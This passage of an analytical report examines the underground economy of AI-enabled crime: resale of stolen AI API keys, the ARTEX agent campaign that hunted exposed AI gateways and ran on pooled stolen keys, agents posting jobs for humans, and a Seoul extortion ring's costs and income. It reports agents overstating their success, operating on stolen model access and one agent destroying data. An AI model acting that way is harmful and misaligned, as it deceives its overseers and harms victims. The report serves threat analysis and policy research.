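It also doesn't show what buyers do with the access. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to an account it controlled and recorded the requests the account received. After about 40 days, thieves sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, and the vast majority were for sexual role-play with invented characters, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. The thieves were apparently running a chatbot service for ordinary paying customers. Buyers in 2026 may be more interested in attacks, but nobody has published a similar breakdown of what the mixers' customers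 ask for.

Other intruders keep the computing power for themselves. Some criminals and state-linked groups install their own models on a victim's cloud servers, where no AI provider can cut the models off. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told the Financial Times that a Chinese espionage group had done this.

### Keys that pay for the search for more keys

From 3 October 2026, ARTEX agents searched the internet for AI applications that companies had left exposed. They tested any API keys they found there and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents ran on models accessed with the pooled keys, and so could keep searching for more. They prioritized gateways, programs a company uses to send requests to several AI providers, because one gateway can hold keys for all of them.

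Amazon learned about the campaign from records the agents sent to its decoy AI services. Cybernews reports that Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the agents were still contacting decoys until mid-November. The two reports could both be right if some agents kept operating after the disruption.

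Amazon directly observed agents trying to use a model service that didn't belong to their operators. It could also read the operators' instructions to the agents, which were to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. These instructions are good evidence of how the operators meant the campaign to work.

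The thefts themselves are less certain, because Amazon couldn't independently verify every result in the records, and agents often overstate their success.

Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", but the records don't show that stolen keys covered all of its costs. The campaign differs from METR's scenario because people directed it, but it shows one way that agents nobody controls could use a model without paying for it.

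Amazon has moderate confidence that separate groups linked to China ran this campaign and other ARTEX activity it recorded. Its evidence includes the language of the prompts, the time-zone settings and the choice of targets.

### Agents for sale

There was much less trade in agents themselves. In the threads up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found nobody selling agents that would set up criminal servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out stolen money. They also found no serious malware for sale that contained a language model. Discussion of agents increased in the first half of 2026, but it was mostly about using them for dull administrative work and running bots.

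They argue that if agents had been useful for such work, guides and paid services would have appeared on the forums, as they did for earlier criminal tools. This argument is reasonable for tools that are hard to set up, but weaker for an attack framework that anyone can download for free, because few people would pay for a criminal version. ARTEX appeared 16 days after the extended study ended, and a company later sold ARTEX Pro openly.

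Free frameworks may also explain why these markets mainly sell access to models. Running a framework on one of the strongest models still costs money and usually requires an account that the provider hasn't banned.

### False accounts and deepfakes

Most platforms send a code by text message before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers, and many sell openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices from data collected between July 2024 and July 2025.

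| Country | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Verification codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and people have to show photo identification to buy them. This suggests that regulating SIM cards can make fake accounts more expensive, though a buyer who doesn't need a Japanese account can choose a cheaper country.

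The advertised price can also understate what a working account costs. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. The rates differed mainly because platforms block many virtual phone numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a $0.26 code works 21% of the time and the vendor gives no refunds, each working account costs about $1.24.

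Even so, codes are a small obstacle for a well-funded operator. At the average price for X, the contractor who planned to run more than 100,000 accounts would pay about $10,000 for codes if they all worked. Keeping the accounts active is harder. Hughes and colleagues found much more discussion in 2026 of phone farms and of services that route traffic through household internet connections, both of which help fake accounts get past platforms' checks.

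The index may also reflect political campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at Brazilians, for example, needs Brazilian numbers. The Cambridge team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, which don't show users' numbers. Demand from influence campaigns could plausibly explain the increases, but prices would also rise if vendors had fewer numbers to sell before an election. The index can't be used to tell accounts run by AI agents from those run by people.

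There is less evidence about deepfake services. Hughes and colleagues found forum users discussing fake images and video for passing identity checks, especially in romance fraud. One user claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to appear on live video with a false face. Users who discussed deepfakes in corporate fraud were mostly speculating or repeating news reports.

In 2023, sellers advertised fabricated nude images of real people for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards work, because people have less reason to pay for an image that a mainstream model will make for free.

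Amazon's evidence about live deepfakes is also weaker than it first appears. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that the attackers who tried to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks failed.

A thief can also pass as someone else by stealing their AI session. When a user logs in, the service issues a token that keeps them logged in, and a thief who copies the token can continue as that user without a password. One group that Google tracks ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in text that contained a live token. The thief looks like an established customer to the AI company, and banning the thief's own accounts doesn't help much if they can keep using other people's.

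### Agents that hire people

Some work, such as answering a call or standing in a particular place, still needs a person. RentAHuman, a public marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February and independently labelled each one for signs of abuse.

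| Kind of abuse | Jobs | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
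| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a one-time password |

These add up to 35 jobs, or 12% of the total, but another count in the same study gives 51. The labels are also broad enough to include a request to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, which could as easily be a stunt as an attack. The interview job is more worrying because it would provide the kind of human help North Korea's remote workers need, although nothing links it to them.

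Of the 303 jobs, 99 arrived through channels meant for software instead of the website. A person can use the same channels, so this doesn't mean an AI agent wrote them. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation and found that one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, many posts reused the same template, and some asked for results to be sent to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could read. These signs are good evidence of automation but weak evidence of an agent making its own decisions, because an ordinary script could have done all of this.

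Workers had even less information about the posters. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. Posters could also change their display names, and one account appeared as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

Few of the jobs led to a hire. The 303 jobs offered 12,049 places, and posters had filled only 0.8% or 2.4% of them, depending on which of the study's figures is right. Of 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page and followed the page as proof, but the poster neither accepted the application nor paid. Posters may be getting some work for free in this way, which the hiring figures would not include. The data cover only the site's first two weeks and are much better evidence of what posters asked for than of what they received.

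### Why vendors and academics disagree

Google describes a fast-growing underground trade, but Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had mainly helped with spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, which were already heavily automated. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming. Novices got little from AI, because they couldn't recognise or fix its mistakes and could already get ready-made attack scripts. From January 2026, many more forum users wrote code with Claude, but often complained that they couldn't make money from the results.

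Part of the disagreement comes from how each side looks for evidence. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out forum threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. It chose 2,603, less than 3% of the total, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. These threads alone gave a misleading impression of what people on the forums were doing, which the random samples corrected. A security company that investigates AI-assisted attacks has a similar problem, because it studies the cases where AI mattered and sees few of the criminals who tried AI and gave up.

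The two sides also observe different people. Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive, and they attract many beginners, while Mandiant investigates intruders who have already broken into large companies. A state-backed group such as Vapor Panda has no reason to ask for advice on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or private conversations.

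The academics and Google agree more than their conclusions suggest. The academics also found an active trade in accounts for mainstream models, and Google reported in September that it had not seen interactive AI bots used successfully in live influence campaigns. The trade in stolen access is well supported by forum posts, decoys and victims' bills. The claim that AI was turning large numbers of beginners into capable attackers had little support on the forums up to July 2026.

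Hughes and colleagues partly credit safeguards, which made misuse slow and unreliable enough to discourage people with little skill. That protection depends on the model. Forum users were already describing DeepSeek's models as less restricted than American ones, and most of the ARTEX operators whose servers investigators have examined chose DeepSeek.

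## What operations cost and what they earn

Stolen API keys and free attack frameworks make an operation cheap to run, but an operator who wants money still needs victims who pay. A simple model covers both sides:

profit = N × (p × q × v − c) − F

Here N is the number of targets, but in the formula from Murray and colleagues it was the number of actors. The chance of getting into a target is p, the chance that a victim then pays is q, and the average payment is v. Attacking one target costs c, whether or not the attack works. F covers costs that don't depend on the number of targets, such as setting up servers and learning to use the software.

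Agents lower c by replacing hours of skilled work with tokens, and they let one operator raise N. Free frameworks lower F, and a better model may raise p. But q and v depend on what victims decide. N multiplies everything in the brackets, so if the average target brings in less than it costs, attacking more targets increases the loss.

### The price of one intrusion

In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The cost depends almost entirely on the price per token.

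| Price per million tokens | Origin of the price | Cost of 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02–0.04 | Check Point's estimate for the cryptocurrency operation | $27–58 |
| $0.10 | Lowest resale price Google reports | $140 |
| $2.30 | AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra | About $3,200 |
| $25 | Highest resale price Google reports | $35,000 |

The lower figures are more realistic for most ARTEX operators, who used cheap DeepSeek models. Many providers also charge less for input that a model has recently read, and ARTEX's planner repeatedly rereads mostly the same record. This discount may be why Check Point's estimate is below even the cheapest resale price. Vapor Panda may have saved more by running models on its own computers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

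The 1.4 billion tokens don't include what the worker agents read or what the agents wrote. They also come from a single intrusion by an espionage group, which may not be typical. The cryptocurrency operation used about 36 billion tokens on a list of 292 targets, or 120 million per target. At Check Point's prices, that is roughly $2.40 to $5 per target, and probably a little less because the agents also attacked targets that weren't on the list.

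### The Seoul extortion ring

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced South Korea's first arrests for large-scale hacking with generative AI. They accuse seven people of breaking into more than 90 organisations over 13 months and stealing 8.2 million records. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) lists 21 golf courses, 12 private academies and three funeral-plan companies among the victims. Three insurance sellers alone lost 3.22 million records.

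The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, had no degree in computing and learned to hack from blogs and YouTube videos. The police said the case showed that individuals could now hack on a large scale with AI's help. The case is weaker evidence that beginners can do so, because he had spent three years doing penetration testing for a security company.

Reports disagree about when he started using AI. Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* dates the group's use of AI tools to September 2025, when the break-ins began. According to 세계일보's *비전공자가 AI로 골프장 등 개인정보 820만건 탈취에 협박까지*, the police said he first used a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, then turned to generative AI in late August 2026. 박 identifies the new software as ARTEX combined with a coding agent, but doesn't name the model. The police timeline fits better because ARTEX didn't exist before late July, though he may have used AI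 occasionally before then.

He broke into about 30 organisations in the year before he started using agents and 60 in little more than 40 days afterwards, about 18 times the earlier rate. Few other cases let us compare the same operator with and without agents, and this one is good evidence that agents can multiply break-ins. The police say he began attacking companies indiscriminately, so some of the increase may have come from easier targets.

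The ring then tried to extort money from 38 of the victims. 정 reports in *AI로 해킹하고 "돈 내놔라"…개인정보 '820만 건' 털었다* that it sent them emails with stolen names, addresses and phone numbers attached, and demanded cryptocurrency worth 360 million won ($272,000) in total. The emails threatened bad publicity and regulatory fines. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that an accomplice used Telegram to recruit people for what the adverts called "simple phone calls". The recruits called and texted the companies' employees to press for payment.

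Only one company paid, and the amount was 300,000 won ($226), according to 조 in *AI로 개인정보 820만 건 유출…3억 6천 요구 일당 검거*. 박 gives the same amount. A subheading in 세계일보 puts the takings at about 300 million won, but the article itself mentions only the demand, so the subheading is probably wrong. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* says all 38 suffered losses, which seems to refer to the theft and threats rather than payments.

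The known income is therefore about $2.50 per organisation breached, or $6 per demand. The true income may be higher, because about 75 victims hadn't reported the crime and some could have paid. Police were still investigating whether any of the data had reached the dark web.

### A worked example

The ring's average demand was about $7,200. The example below combines that figure with numbers from another case and some invented ones, so it shows how the model works but doesn't estimate any real operator's income.

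| Term | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| N, number of targets | 1,000 | Invented |
| p, chance of entry | 10% | Invented |
| q, chance of payment | 1 in 38 | Seoul ring |
| v, average payment | $7,200 | Seoul ring's average demand |
| c, cost per target | $4 | Cryptocurrency operation |
| F, fixed cost | $5,000 | Invented |

The operator breaks into 100 targets, and on average 2.6 pay, which brings in about $19,000. After $4,000 for tokens and the $5,000 fixed cost, about $10,000 is left. If each victim who pays sends only $226, as the one in South Korea did, the income is about $600 and the operator loses $8,400.

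The operator breaks even if one victim in 80 pays the full demand, or if two in five pay $226. If each target cost $140, the price of Vapor Panda's token use at the lowest resale rate, one victim in five would have to pay in full.

This supports part of the argument by Zhuo and colleagues that mass attacks can be profitable at low success rates. In the example, the operation makes a profit even though only one target in 380 pays. But the profit depends on payments staying close to the amount demanded. The Seoul ring succeeded at break-ins far more often than it needed to and still earned almost nothing.

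The example also leaves out people's time. If the Seoul ringleader valued a year of his work at $20,000 (an invented figure), three of the 38 companies would have had to pay in full to cover it. For a small ring, the hours people spend on extortion may matter much more than the price of tokens.

### Tailored extortion

Agents might also raise the payments if they tailor each demand to what they find on a victim's machine, as Zhuo and colleagues expect. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that most victims probably have something they would pay more to protect than access to their files.

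Researchers had a language model look for secrets in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of those it flagged were real. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, and nearly a third of its results were false alarms. Without human help, the model also found material that could be used for blackmail, such as an executive's affair with another employee.

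Searching the emails for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The models still cost less than a dollar per employee. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra expense is worthwhile if a stolen password is worth more than about $0.40.

The experiment is good evidence that models can find compromising material cheaply, but it doesn't show whether people would pay to keep it secret, because the researchers didn't send anyone a demand. Mistakes may also do more harm to the attacker in blackmail than in break-ins. Carlini and colleagues reason that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. But a blackmailer who threatens to reveal an affair that never happened has alerted the victim and gained nothing.

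The Seoul ring is weak evidence against the value of tailoring threats to each victim, since it seems to have made similar threats about fines and publicity to very different businesses. A model might have found something more damaging in the internal documents the ring stole. The customer records would probably have been less useful, because a golf club's list of phone numbers may not contain any secrets.

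Some people in the industry say that criminals already tailor their demands. In 동아일보's *챗GPT 알려준대로 따라하니 비전문가도 10분만에 해킹 성공* (2025), Jeong Jae-yong, the security chief of the South Korean company Dunamu, said that criminals were using chatbots to negotiate ransoms and AI to pick out the most valuable data to leak. He didn't describe a particular case, so his account is weak evidence of how often this happens or how well it works.

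### Where the bottleneck moves

The Seoul ring had already broken into more than 90 organisations but sent extortion demands to only 38 of them. One reason may be that it was losing staff. In July, weeks before the ringleader turned to ARTEX, police began arresting the accomplices who contacted victims. Break-ins therefore sped up while the ring had fewer people to press for payment.

Agents could take over some of this work. ViKing, an automated caller that researchers tested on volunteers, handled whole conversations for about a dollar per successful call. A ring that used such a system wouldn't have to recruit strangers on Telegram, and the police would have fewer accomplices to arrest.

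It would still have to persuade companies that paying was worthwhile. The samples of stolen data probably convinced them that the theft was real, but a company that pays can't check whether the thief has kept a copy. A ransomware attacker has something more concrete to sell, the decryption key, but only if it keeps the key, which JADEPUFFER's agent didn't do.

An earlier ring in South Korea avoided this problem by taking the money directly. Between July 2023 and April 2025, it took 39 billion won (about $28 million) from 16 people, according to KBS World's *Group Arrested on Suspicion of Stealing Personal Info*. The ring forged identity cards, opened 118 mobile phone lines in victims' names and used the lines to get into their accounts. Reports of the case don't mention AI.

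This ring looked for wealthy people from the start (박, 2025, *213억원 해킹하고도 더 뜯으려… 기관 사칭해 가족들까지 찾아가*). After taking 21.3 billion won from one victim, it posed as officials and approached the victim's family for more. The average loss was about $1.75 million, nearly 8,000 times the Seoul extortion ring's only known payment. Agents might have helped with the website break-ins that supplied the personal data, but most of the money came from choosing the right people and getting past their banks' identity checks. Even so, the ring failed to take another 25 billion won from ten people.

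Collecting the money also creates evidence. Cryptocurrency avoids banks at first, but most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, and the thief eventually has to exchange the coins for money or goods. An agent can split a payment among many wallets, but someone still has to trust an exchange or a money launderer with the proceeds.

The risk of arrest also rises with the number of victims. In the AI-assisted case, 15 of about 90 victims reported the crime, or one in six. At that rate, if victims decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is about 40% with five victims and one in 56,000 with 60. The investigation began with a single complaint, and victims' server logs later helped the police identify the ringleader. The profit model omits this risk, so it overstates how worthwhile it is to attack many targets from within reach of the police.

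Operators abroad face less risk, but they can still be caught. Police first heard about the earlier ring in September 2023 and caught two of its leaders in Thailand in May 2025, after searching guest records from hotels across Bangkok. One of the two didn't arrive in South Korea until May 2026, according to the Justice Ministry (법무부) announcement *해외 해킹 조직의 총책급 범죄인, 태국에서 범죄인인도* (2026). An operator in a country that refuses to cooperate may never be arrested.

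### Why spies face a different limit

An intelligence service doesn't need its victims to pay, so q and v don't apply to it. It weighs the value of the information against the cost and risk of getting it. A $35,000 bill for tokens would make most of the extortion schemes described here unprofitable, but might be trivial to a government that wants a foreign ministry's email.

Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis because states could already afford sophisticated attacks and would gain little from the models of 2025. They may have been right that the models would do little to make states' attacks more sophisticated, but they underestimated how many more targets states could reach. For example, Help Net Security reports that Vapor Panda's list of targets grew when it adopted ARTEX.

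A spy agency's main limits are probably attention and the need for secrecy. Someone has to decide which ministries matter and what to look for once the AI agents are inside. Models can help read the stolen material, as the Enron test suggests, but the agency still needs people who can judge whether a document is important or true.

Secrecy is harder to automate. A criminal who alarms one company can try the next, but if a spy agency's noisy attack leads a ministry to replace its old keys, the agency may lose access it had planned to use for years. The agency therefore has reason to use fewer AI agents than it can afford, especially against its most valuable targets.

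### How uncertain the risk estimates are

Quantitative models of AI-enabled crime multiply several uncertain numbers, so the errors can compound into a very large one. The Seoul ring received one payment from 38 demands. The 95% confidence interval for the true payment rate runs from about 0.07% to 14%, roughly a 200-fold range. The resale price of tokens varies by a factor of 250. Small changes in these assumptions can make a profitable operation unprofitable.

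The Seoul case gives a measurement to compare with the estimates of AI's effect in Murray and colleagues' model, most of which came from language models. The number of successful attacks per actor (A × P in the model) rose about 18-fold for one operator. This doesn't show that every attacker would see the same increase, because this operator already had relevant experience and may have switched to easier targets.

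Their model estimates harm to victims, which can be very different from an attacker's income. The Seoul ring's known earnings were $226, but it exposed millions of people's personal information. JADEPUFFER's agent destroyed data without any known payment. Poor returns may eventually discourage operators like these, but each new operator can do a lot of damage before learning that the attacks don't pay.
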